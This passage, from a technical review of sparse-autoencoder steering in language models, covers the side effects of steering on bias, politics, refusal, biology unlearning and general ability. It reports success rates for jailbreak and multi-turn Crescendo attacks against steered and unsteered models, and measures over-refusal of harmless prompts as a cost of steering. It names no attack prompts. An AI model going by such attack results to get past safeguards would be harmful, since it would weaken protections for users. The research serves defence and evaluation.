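The rise in gender bias is surprising because "awareness" of bias would be expected to reduce it. Anthropic's researchers note that their automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a latent and "do not necessarily indicate the directionality". The nurse example suggests that, because this latent activates on statements about which gender predominates in a profession, steering with it may lead the model to treat such statements as a reason to pick "she". On an ambiguous BBQ question,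 answering from group averages counts as bias. The researchers offer a related explanation, that the model overemphasises gender bias in its answers and this registers as more bias on the metric. A multiple-choice score also doesn't reflect caveats like the one about male nurses at factor 5.

So the on-target result probably occurred because the latent's label names the right topic but is misleading about the direction. The age result is harder to explain because, as the researchers note, the latent does not necessarily fire in contexts related to age bias, so its activating texts did not indicate this effect.

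The latent may represent something wider than gender, such as generalising about people from the group they belong to. Its label came from the texts that activate it most, which are about men and women at work. If the latent is wider, increasing it in a question about a young person and an old one would make the model generalise about age too. The change in guessing described above could also explain the result, since it would raise the score in any category where the guesses lean towards a stereotype, whatever the latent represents.

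Accuracy figures might seem able to test this, since more guessing on ambiguous questions means more wrong answers. The appendix reports that BBQ accuracy fell somewhat for "neutrality and impartiality" and for a latent about gender norms and discrimination, and stayed largely unchanged for the rest, which include "gender bias awareness". But pooled accuracy is a blunt instrument here. If three guesses in four fit the stereotype, as in the invented model above, a 13-point rise in age bias from extra guessing requires a 26-point fall in accuracy on the ambiguous age questions. Averaged over nine categories and two kinds of passage with equal weight, that is a drop of about 1.4 points:

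26 ÷ (9 × 2) ≈ 1.4

A change that small would be easy to miss on a plot with 29 noisy lines. Accuracy on the ambiguous age questions alone would be a much better test.

Age bias may also be sensitive to steering in general. When the researchers turned up the "multiple perspectives" latent from factor 0 to 5, age bias fell by 17%, more than twice the fall for disability bias and far more than the 3% fall in the overall score. Steering the two balance-related latents also affected age, disability status and physical appearance most. If age bias responds strongly to many latents, its response to a gender latent is weaker evidence of what that latent represents. The appendix plots category scores for a range of latents, but the researchers don't use the Asian food latent or any other unrelated one as a baseline for how much age bias changes under arbitrary steering.

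### The political questions

Steering with the pro-life latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, the clearest on-target result in the study. A model whose answers had only become more random would move towards choosing each option half the time, so randomness could explain the rise only if the model had given almost no anti-abortion answers before steering.

By contrast, the 21.6-point rise in anti-immigration answers under the pro-life latent could be an effect of randomness. If the model normally chooses the anti-immigration option less than half the time, anything that makes its choices more random will raise the figure. A low normal rate seems plausible, because the left-wing latent's curve started at 25% at factor −5, where steering was pushing against left-wing ideas. Anthropic's researchers write that the pro-life latent had the largest impact on anti-immigration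 answers, but in their figures the political neutrality latent raised them more (24 points), and the left-wing and discrimination latents each lowered them by 25 points.

The latent about immigrants taking jobs moved the score by a surprisingly small 3.9 points, while four other latents moved it by more than 20. Much of the 5.5-fold ratio comes from that weak response. The label covers one economic claim about immigration, and people write about that claim both to make it and to rebut it. If the latent fires on both kinds of text, it could track the topic accurately, but there is no obvious reason for steering with it to push opinions one way. Steering might also raise anti-immigration answers on questions about wages and lower them on others, leaving a small average change.

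The researchers favour another explanation for the pro-life result, which is that the concepts themselves may be correlated. In American political writing, opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often come from the same people, and a language model learns from that writing. Two results support this explanation. Steering with the left-wing latent lowered both scores, as a general left–right dimension would, and in a small prompting experiment in the appendix, prompts about abortion also shifted answers about immigration. If this explanation is right, the model already associates the two views, and steering with the latent only reveals that association.

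Additional questions could show whether steering makes the model's choices random or the pro-life latent pushes them to the right by association. If choices become random, scores should move towards 50% from either side. If the latent pushes the model to the right, answers should move right even on issues where the model already leans that way. The abortion and immigration data aren't enough to separate these explanations if the unsteered model starts on the same side of both issues.

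The political neutrality latent raises a similar difficulty with its 50% result. It took anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, and the researchers interpret 50% as neutrality on the issue. But a model can reach 50% in several ways:

- It weighs each question and finds the two sides equally persuasive.
- It has stopped attending to the content and picks at random, or always picks the same letter when the order of the options varies.
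- It holds firm views that happen to favour the anti-abortion option on half of the questions.

The 10 answers per question could separate firm views from balance or indifference. A model with firm views would give the same answer to a question nearly every time, while a balanced or indifferent model would split its answers on most questions. Distinguishing balance from indifference would take free-form answers, where a neutral model could set out both sides and an indifferent one would have little to say. MMLU accuracy held up at factor 5, so the model could still choose sensibly among options when it knew the answer, but this is little evidence of whether it was weighing the abortion questions or was indifferent to them. On the anti-abortion side of the scale, an 18-point rise looks like a shift in opinion, and only the label makes it look like neutrality.

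### The two latents that lowered bias

Turning up either the "neutrality and impartiality" latent or the "multiple perspectives and balance" latent tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories within the sweet spot. BBQ accuracy held steady across the range for "multiple perspectives" but fell slightly for "neutrality".

BBQ's design may explain the drop in accuracy. A model that answered "can't be determined" to every question would get a perfect 0 for bias on ambiguous passages but would get every informative passage wrong. Steering towards neutrality may make the model somewhat more reluctant to name anyone, which is right when the passage lacks the information and wrong when the passage contains it. "Multiple perspectives" seems to avoid this trade-off, but confirming that would require separate scores for the two kinds of passage, because an increase in correct "can't be determined"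 answers on ambiguous questions can hide an equal loss on informative ones.

The improvement may also be narrower than the nine categories suggest. Raising the steering factor for "multiple perspectives" from 0 to 5 reportedly lowered the score by 17% for age, 7% for disability and about 3% overall. If these are percentage points and the categories carry equal weight, age and disability alone would lower the overall score by about 2.7 points ((17 + 7) ÷ 9). The weights may not be equal, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that steering did little for several of the other seven categories.

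The label "neutrality" doesn't refer to any particular social group, so a fall in bias across all nine categories could count as an on-target effect. But the label gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy on questions that have a clear answer.

### The researchers' own caveats

Anthropic's researchers are frank about the weaknesses of the study, and the findings hold up differently against each one.

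Noise is the smallest threat to the main results. With 10 answers per question, the curves fluctuate, and the researchers mention that this is especially visible around factor 0. At exactly 0 the model is the same for every latent, so any spread between the 29 curves there is sampling noise. That spread could have served as an error bar for the rest of the grid, but the researchers don't give a number for it. In the illustrative 500-question evaluation above, a result picked from 261 cells needed a change of nearly 4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The effects of 10 points or more are well above that, but the immigration latent's 3.9 points are not. The ratio of 5.5 could therefore be quite different in a second run, though the pro-life latent would very likely still have the larger effect.

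Steering the question along with the answer is a more serious problem. In a multiple-choice test the response can be a single letter, so nearly all the steered tokens belong to the question. If a gender latent is strongly active at every word of an age question, the model may no longer read it as a question about age. The 13-point rise could then partly reflect a change in how the model reads the question, which is a real effect of steering but different from a change in how it judges old people. The same applies to the rise in anti-immigration answers. The researchers suggest steering only the tokens of the model's response.

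The researchers also worry that adding a direction regardless of context may put the model in extreme or "ungrammatical" internal states. They list multiplicative steering, which rescales a latent only where it is already active, as one alternative. Steering the gender latent this way would not affect age questions where the latent is inactive. The rise in age bias therefore shows the effect of adding the decoder direction to such questions, but it is not evidence that the latent contributes to age bias when the model runs normally.

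Templeton and colleagues report that about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million live ones. The study covers roughly one in 400,000 of those. Since the researchers chose the 29 for their connection to bias and politics, their results can't give a rate of off-target effects for latents in general. A typical latent might have much weaker effects on BBQ, and it might also have large effects on something that none of the evaluations covers.

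The 29 latents cover even gender only partially. Templeton and colleagues list other gender-related latents from the same SAE, including one for discussions of whether women should hold positions of power and one for women's capabilities and achievements, but neither is among the 29. If steering with several gender latents raised age bias, the cause would more likely be the model's own association between gender and age bias or the benchmark's sensitivity. If only "gender bias awareness" did so, that latent itself would be a more likely cause.

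### Newer models and nearby studies

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the grid on a model newer than Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from March 2024. Outside researchers can't rerun the original because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Anthropic's researchers thought a larger SAE might give narrower effects, but they did not test this. For now, the sizes in the table are best treated as specific to this model and SAE.

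O'Brien and colleagues, who steered refusal in Phi-3 Mini at about the same time, describe the Anthropic study as finding fewer biased answers at the expense of performance. That describes the neutrality latent fairly but omits the latents that raised bias. *CorrSteer* (2025) reverses the Anthropic study's approach, starting from benchmarks and looking for latents in Gemma-2 2B whose activity correlates with good outcomes. On BBQ, some of the latents it finds have fitting labels, such as one for terms about racism and social injustice. On HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests, two of the top latents have labels about semicolons and forms of the verb "to be", with correlations of about 0.69. Searching the labels for "harm" would have missed both. The labels may be poor, or the latents may track the format of a refusal.

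*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, fixes two gaps in the Anthropic design. It tests two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models and reports BBQ bias separately for ambiguous and informative passages. It also plots off-target damage against how strongly the steered text expresses the intended concept, so readers can compare methods at equal on-target strength.

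Interventions that don't use SAE latents can also change biases they don't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) examined techniques meant to reduce one kind of bias and found that they often changed other kinds, and that general ability got significantly worse in most runs. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) looks for the same spillover by training three open models against gender bias and measuring nine attributes before and after. These methods differ too much from latent steering to compare effect sizes. But because the spillover also occurs without an SAE, the rise in age bias when a gender latent is steered is weaker evidence of a faulty latent than it would otherwise be.

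## Losses of general ability when one latent is clamped

Anthropic's researchers ran their bias tests only at steering factors between −5 and 5, where general ability held up. O'Brien and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) used stronger steering to make Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests without retraining it. Clamping the latent increased refusals but also made the model much worse at exam questions and school maths.

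### A refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini

The SAE reads the residual stream after the model's sixth layer, where the training loss was far lower than at the other layers the researchers tried. To find refusal latents, they started with the 52 that were active on at least two tokens while the model refused a request for a manual on making a petrol bomb. They clamped each one at 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, some worded to disguise their purpose. Latent 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 97%.

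They then ran full evaluations with this latent clamped to 10 and to 12. For comparison, they instructed the unsteered model to behave responsibly and avoid harmful content, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The table gives the results as percentages. XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about killing a computer process, sound dangerous but are harmless.

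| Setting | Unsafe refused (Wild Guard) | Safe refused (Wild Guard) | Safe refused (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

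Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 added 5 points to the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, but it also added 28 points to the refusal rate on safe prompts and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 points on GSM8K.

The system prompt left general ability almost untouched, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts to 55%, higher than with either clamp. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, the prompt had poor control specificity but good general specificity, while the latent did badly on both. The prompt and the clamps aren't matched for on-target strength, because the prompt raised refusals on Wild Guard by only 11 points. But the prompt did at least as well as the latent on Crescendo, a test in which another language model works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the unsteered model, 29% with the system prompt and 33% with the latent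 clamped at 12.

### Why refusals don't explain the lower scores

The steered model refuses more often, but O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers to any of the benchmarks, so its lower scores don't appear to come from refusing questions it could have answered. The breakdown of MMLU by subject also counts against that explanation, because every category lost accuracy, including maths, where little could trigger a refusal. At a clamp of 12, high-school world history fell from 81% to 27% and college mathematics from 35% to 30%. Mathematics fell less mostly because it started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

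Some of the MMLU loss comes from the way the model answered. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread about evenly. Suppose it picked a letter regardless of the question on a share p of the questions and answered the rest as well as before. Its accuracy would then be

68.8(1 − p) + 25p

which equals 36.0 when p is about 0.75. On this simple model, the clamp made the model ignore three questions in four. The real behaviour was probably messier, with some questions answered carelessly rather than ignored.

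A habit of choosing C can't explain the drop on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. One problem the steered model got wrong describes a building with 15 floors of 8 flats, three-quarters of them occupied, and asks how many are empty. The model didn't refuse to answer, but it gave 270 instead of 30.

### Other latents and another model

O'Brien and colleagues also steered latent 216, which they interpreted as a philosophy latent after reading examples, to test whether the losses were specific to refusal. Turning it up made the model bring philosophy into unrelated answers. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of the self. It also credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases by more than with the refusal latent.

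So clamping a latent whose label has nothing to do with refusal can also lower accuracy. But this is one example, and the latent came from the 52 that were active during a refusal. Of the other latents in that set, the researchers reported benchmark scores only for 20528, the second-strongest refusal latent. Clamping it at 12 lowered MMLU accuracy about as much as clamping latent 22373 at 10 (to 57.5% against 58.6%), but lowered GSM8K accuracy less (to 76.9% against 70.0%). It also raised refusals of unsafe prompts less, to 79%.

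Clamping both refusal latents to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 98.8%, only 3 points more than clamping latent 22373 alone did. Refusals of safe prompts rose to 90%, and accuracy fell to 26% on MMLU, which is close to guessing, and to 8% on GSM8K.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the search in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found two promising refusal latents, and saw the same pattern. The table gives results at three clamps, as percentages. These clamps are lower than those for Phi-3 Mini, but the two SAEs' scales may not be comparable.

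| Clamp | Latent | Unsafe refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.8 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| 2.0 | 28305 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| 2.0 | 22992 | 73.1 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| 2.5 | 28305 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| 2.5 | 22992 | 76.5 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| 3.0 | 28305 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |
| 3.0 | 22992 | 81.0 | 57.6 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

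Clamping either latent at 3 cut GSM8K accuracy to about 7%, but only latent 22992 made TruthfulQA accuracy collapse. The choice of latent also matters when the on-target effects are equal. Latent 28305 at 2.0 and latent 22992 at 2.5 both brought refusals of unsafe prompts to 76.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell by 2 points in one case and 40 in the other.

The main text of the paper gives a 60.65% refusal rate for Llama on safe XSTest prompts with latent 28305 clamped at 2.5, but the appendix gives 8.00% for the same setting. The larger number is almost certainly a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score in the row for that setting.

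### Removing biology knowledge with one latent

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, report much smaller side effects from steering a latent down. They tried to make small Google models forget hazardous biology and tested them on multiple-choice questions from the WMDP-bio benchmark. They kept only the questions a model got right in all 24 orderings of the options, to make sure it knew the answer beforehand. For Gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

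The main example from Farrell and colleagues is latent 9163 in an SAE for the model's ninth layer. It fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, with a maximum activation of about 11 on the biology questions. They clamped it to a negative value on tokens where it was already active and left it at zero elsewhere.

One test used a single question, about antibiotic resistance in bats, and varied the clamp from 0 to −200. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the correct option a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall between −10 and −15. By about −20, a magnitude nearly twice the latent's maximum activation, the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects such as geography and US history didn't drop at any clamp down to −30. The model's loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly it predicts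 the next token, rose steeply below −20 but stayed very small.

Clamping the latent to values between about −20 and −30 removed the answer without measurable damage elsewhere. However, there were only 97 unrelated questions, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true loss of up to about 3% on such questions.

It is also unclear what the model lost. A model that no longer knew the answer should guess, and so be right in about 6 of the 24 orderings of the options. On the bat question it was right in 5, which is close to guessing, but in the ordering the researchers examined closely it chose one wrong option with near certainty. For other latents and questions, it was right in anywhere from 0 to 22 orderings. On 39 of the 172 target questions, the model chose the right option in every ordering even when the researchers left out the question. Some of the measured loss may therefore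 be a loss of test-taking shortcuts rather than of biology knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only the biology latents changed the answer with little damage elsewhere.

### Several biology latents at once

Removing the knowledge needed to answer more than a few questions required clamping several latents. For this, the researchers switched to Gemma-2-2b-it and an SAE with about 16,000 latents at the model's third layer. They discarded latents that were active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on hazardous biology text, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50. Karvonen and colleagues later turned this procedure into SAEBench's unlearning test.

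Clamping ten latents worked best, adding less loss on web text than clamping 20 or 50. The number of latents made no clear difference to accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. At a similar level of forgetting, all of these sets reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, a method that changes the model's weights by further training, although they seemed to add less loss on web text. Whether the SAE method counts as more specific than RMU depends on which side effect matters more.

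Clamping a single latent has small side effects partly because the clamp acts only where the latent fires. A latent for natural selection rarely fires on questions about geography, so the model runs almost unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues similarly protected Phi-3 Mini's general ability by steering only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. The model then refused 86% of unsafe prompts and scored 66.2% on MMLU, compared with 36.0% under constant steering. In both cases, general benchmarks mostly measure the unsteered model, so they don't show how steering along the latent's decoder direction would affect answers to unrelated questions.

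Farrell and colleagues tested whether the effect of clamping depends on where a latent fires or on the direction it adds. Whenever a selected biology latent fired, they clamped a random latent instead. In Gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less of the target knowledge and added more loss on web text, so the biology directions themselves mattered. In Gemma-2b-it, the model with latent 9163, the random directions worked just as well. The selected latents in that model may have acted mainly as detectors of biology text, and any large change to the activations at those tokens may have been enough to spoil the answer. If so, the effect was specific because the latents fire mainly on biology text, and it is not evidence that their decoder directions carry biology knowledge.

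### Smaller losses from sets of latents

Researchers in 2026 have reported gains in safety with less loss of usefulness, mostly by steering many latents together. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They compared latent activations on the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it, and selected the latents that shifted most consistently. They then steered each selected latent back towards its level on the plain request, by its average shift times a common multiplier.

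The measures of usefulness were MMLU, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions), and a language model's rating of how fluent the replies to harmful requests were. The table gives changes in points for the safest setting that kept the loss on each measure within 10 points, and for the safest setting regardless of losses.

| Model | Limit on losses | Safety | Fluency | IFEval | MMLU |
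|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 10 points | +9.4 | 0 | −9.4 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b | None | +45.7 | −80.2 | −40.2 | −5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 10 points | +14.3 | −0.1 | −9.1 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | None | +42.7 | −100.0 | −56.7 | −30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 10 points | +6.5 | −4.0 | −6.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | None | +31.8 | −99.8 | −55.2 | −3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 10 points | +17.1 | −7.7 | −7.4 | −0.6 |
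| Qwen-2.5-7b | None | +45.9 | −93.6 | −50.2 | −0.9 |

With the limit in place, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 3 points in every model, and most of the loss was in following instructions. Without a limit, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point while the fluency of its replies collapsed, so a researcher who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the model had kept its general ability.

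These results come from steering many latents. Assogba and colleagues found that effective defence often required tens to hundreds. They suggest that earlier studies, including O'Brien and colleagues', did badly because they steered only a handful and may have relied too heavily on automatic labels. O'Brien and colleagues selected latents by their effects, so the point about labels doesn't apply to them.

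The number of latents may matter less than it seems. Because the decoder is linear, adding fixed amounts to any number of latents is the same as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each steered token:

v = α Σᵢ Δᵢdᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the average shift of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and α is the multiplier. Steering with a set of 100 latents is therefore still steering along one direction. Unlike clamping a single latent, it combines latents in proportions that come from shifts real prompts produce. This fits Templeton and colleagues' suspicion about why single latents need such extreme clamps. However, no single label describes the intervention. The 25 highest-ranked latents for Llama include ones with labels about free speech, music artists and health-conscious drinks.

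In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) also steered sets of latents, in two small Qwen3.5 models. For each harmful prompt, they set to zero the latents that most supported the model's harmful reply, and they raised a fixed set of refusal latents for the first few tokens of the reply. Scores on two difficult question sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, largely held up. In the same tests, earlier SAE methods often had too little effect on disguised requests, or lowered the rate of harmful replies only because the model's output collapsed. A judge that looks only for harm counts a collapsed reply as a success, which could also inflate the on-target score of a single latent.

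### Shared mechanism, excessive strength or a poor SAE

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the latents behind refusal may be entangled with general ability. On this view, the lost accuracy would come from the model itself, because the circuits that produce refusals are also used for other tasks. In one experiment, they multiplied latent 22373's value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU accuracy at 67.7%, but multiplying by 250 reduced it to 43.7%. This could only happen if the encoder gave the latent a nonzero value on ordinary exam questions. But the researchers multiplied the value before the SAE discarded all but the 32 largest values, so the latent may contribute nothing on such questions when the model runs normally.

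Other results make it unlikely that refusal itself causes these losses. The system prompt made Phi-3 Mini refuse more without lowering its MMLU or GSM8K scores by more than a point, and the philosophy latent, which is not a refusal latent, lowered accuracy. Two Llama latents with equal effects on refusal had very different effects on GSM8K. A particular latent might still share a mechanism with general ability, which would explain why TruthfulQA accuracy fell sharply with latent 22992 but not with 28305.

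Excessive strength explains more of the evidence. The losses grow steeply with the clamp in both models, and GSM8K accuracy in Llama collapsed at the same clamp for both latents. At lower strengths the losses can be small. With both Phi-3 Mini latents clamped to 4, a type of attack that adds an optimised string of text to the prompt succeeded 13% of the time instead of 54%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points and GSM8K accuracy did not fall. But such low clamps don't always have the intended effect. In the initial experiments with single latents, Phi-3 Mini's replies mostly began to change only at clamps above 10, where accuracy was already falling.

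If steering strength alone caused the damage, a random latent at the same strength would do similar damage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of this kind. Steering with a random latent pushed refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, while steering with the chosen latent raised refusals of unsafe prompts to as much as 95%. The near-zero refusal rate could mean that the model complied with everything or that it wrote nonsense, but in either case the random latent changed its behaviour drastically.

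In Phi-3 Mini, clamping any of 52 latents at 12 shifted the residual stream by the same amount wherever that latent was inactive. For 34 of the 52, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts stayed within 8 points of the unsteered rate, so a shift of that size doesn't always disturb refusal. It may still disturb accuracy. Running MMLU and GSM8K on all 52 would be a simple way to test this, since their strengths are already matched.

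A poor SAE is the hardest explanation to assess, because an SAE can be poor in two ways. The first is that it reconstructs the activations badly, which would damage the model even without steering. This didn't happen in Phi-3 Mini. When O'Brien and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction without steering, MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.2. The main experiments also added back the error term, which removes these differences.

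Reconstruction error may be a larger problem in Farrell and colleagues' experiments with sets of latents. Their SAE for Gemma-2-2b-it came from a version of the model without instruction training, and using its reconstruction raised the loss on web text by 0.89. Assuming the loss is in nats, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 2.4 times lower.

An SAE can also reconstruct well and still have latents that combine several things. The Phi-3 Mini SAE has only 24,576 latents, so one of them may cover refusal along with something that a larger SAE would separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest trying larger SAEs for this reason. Standard measures of SAE quality may not help in choosing one. Assogba and colleagues compared 13 SAEs at the same layer and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction error reliably predicted how much usefulness the model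 lost with each one for a given gain in safety. They used sets of latents, so results with a single latent could depend more on the choice of SAE.

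## Whether a latent has the same effect in every context

Most scores in the earlier sections are averages over hundreds of prompts, and an average can hide large differences between prompts. For example, steering with Anthropic's latent about immigrants taking jobs barely changed the average score, but it may have shifted the answers to different questions in opposite directions.

Because a label is a general description, someone who steers a latent labeled "France" expects the same kind of change in a sentence about wine as in one about elections. If the effect differs from sentence to sentence, the label can still describe when the latent fires, but it doesn't help much in predicting what steering will do.

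Steering directions learned from labelled examples often have different effects in different contexts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes and behaviour. The average effect was in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions steering moved the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was lower where the training examples shifted the activations in similar directions.

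*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traces part of this inconsistency to the test format, specifically the model's preference for particular answers, such as "Yes" over "No" or A over B. The behaviour being steered also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews the 2024 results, notes that how well a behaviour could be steered was strongly correlated between a Llama model and a Qwen model.

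In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues asked a similar question about individual SAE latents. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes the same latent in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the model's output.

### Removing one latent in many contexts

Ablating a latent subtracts zd from the SAE's reconstruction x̂, where z is the latent's activation and d is its decoder direction. The direction of this shift is the same in every context, and only its size varies. The effect on the output is harder to predict because later layers combine the shift with everything else in the passage, so the same shift can change different logits in different sentences.

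FEGA measures the effect in four steps:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the latent is active at the token under study.
2. In each context, run the later layers once on x̂ and once on x̂ − zd, and subtract the logits: Δ = logits(x̂ − zd) − logits(x̂).
3. Discard changes that are zero, and scale the others to length one: v = Δ / ‖Δ‖.
4. Find the simplest shape that describes the set of scaled changes.

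Each Δ has one number for every token in the model's vocabulary. A positive number means that removing the latent raised that token's logit, so the latent had been lowering it.

The scaling in step 3 prevents a few contexts with large effects from dominating the comparison, but it also hides how uneven the effects are. Hoang and colleagues give an example with effects of sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10, all pointing the same way. Removing this latent would do almost nothing in three of the four contexts. They therefore report variation in size separately, as a warning alongside the shape.

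### Scoring agreement between effects

The score for a single shared direction is the average cosine between every pair of scaled changes. The cosine of two vectors of length one is their dot product, so for n contexts

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ vᵢ · vₖ, summed over all i ≠ k

With two contexts, C is the cosine between the two changes. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, "French" and "Paris", each change would be a pair of numbers, one for each token in that order.

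| Change in context A | Change in context B | After scaling | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 |
| (−3, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | −1 |
| (−3, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 0 |

In the top row, removing the latent lowers the logit for "French" in both contexts, so the effects have the same direction, though one is three times as large. In the middle row, removal lowers the logit for "French" in one context and raises it in the other. In the bottom row, removal affects a different word in each context, so the effects are at right angles.

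With more contexts, a low score can have several causes. If removal lowers "French" in two contexts and raises it in two others, two of the six pairs agree and four oppose, so C = (2 − 4) / 6, or about −0.33. But this latent is quite orderly, because it only ever affects one word. Hoang and colleagues therefore test for other shapes when the effects don't share one direction:

- Opposite directions on one line: removal has one effect in some contexts and its reverse in others, as in the example above.
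- Several clusters: the effects fall into a few groups, and the contexts within each group agree.
- A low-dimensional space: the effects vary, but they are all mixtures of a few basic changes.
- A steady average with structured variation: the effects share a common part, and the deviations from it are mixtures of a few basic changes.
- Diffuse: the effects spread over many directions.

Some latents fit none of these descriptions, and Hoang and colleagues call their shape undefined. Calling their effects diffuse would instead require positive evidence that the effects spread over many directions. Latents with fewer than eight usable contexts are not assigned a shape.

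FEGA's main requirement for classifying a latent as having a single shared direction is a C of at least 0.80. If every pair of effects had the same cosine, this would mean angles of about 37° or less between them. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so a latent with a C of 0.5 would have far more consistent effects than chance would produce, but FEGA still wouldn't classify it as having a single direction.

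### Latents for stored facts and latents for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape of a latent's effects to depend on its role. They call a latent "value-like" if it is tied to information the model learned in training, such as which country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it is tied to an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. Removing a value-like latent might affect the same tokens every time, while removing a pointer-like latent for copying should affect whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

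Earlier research suggests that language models represent operations separately from the words they apply to. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts that demonstrated a task, and found that adding them made a model carry out the task on new inputs, including ordinary text. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) identifies SAE latents in Gemma 1 2B that are tied to carrying out a task. These latents are active mostly on the arrow between an example's input and its output, and one is active on the word "and" when an antonym is about to follow.

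To find latents for operations, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do:

- Copying: find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and give the word that followed it.
- Lookup: give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words.
- Made-up categories: complete a rule such as "every storpist is a stopin", using invented words defined in the prompt.
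- Translation: translate a word after seeing a few examples in the same format.

Each task had 50,000 examples from 1,000 groups of similar prompts. The researchers kept latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of all examples and, in at least 90% of the groups, on at least 90% of the queries. This left 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and SAE.

Translation is a mixed case because the prompt sets the task but the model must already know the words. The latents for stored facts came from RAVEL's questions about which country a city is in.

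The researchers also checked that the latents for operations mattered to the tasks. They ablated all the latents in each set at once and compared the result with ablating 20 random sets matched for how often and how strongly they fired. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, ablating the chosen set hurt performance more than ablating a random set did on average. The gap varied widely. In one SAE, ablating nine lookup latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. In another, ablating five copying latents left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

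A latent can pass the 90% test without being specific to any task, because the test doesn't require it to be inactive on other text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of text and found some that track position in the text or bind together parts of the context. Some of the latents for operations could be similarly general.

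Even so, the two groups don't appear to be arbitrary samples from the same dictionary. None of the latents for operations were in the RAVEL set for the same SAE. In one SAE, the RAVEL set covers about a fifth of the dictionary, so we would expect it to include about 15 of the 78 latents for made-up categories by chance.

### The shapes in Gemma-2-2B

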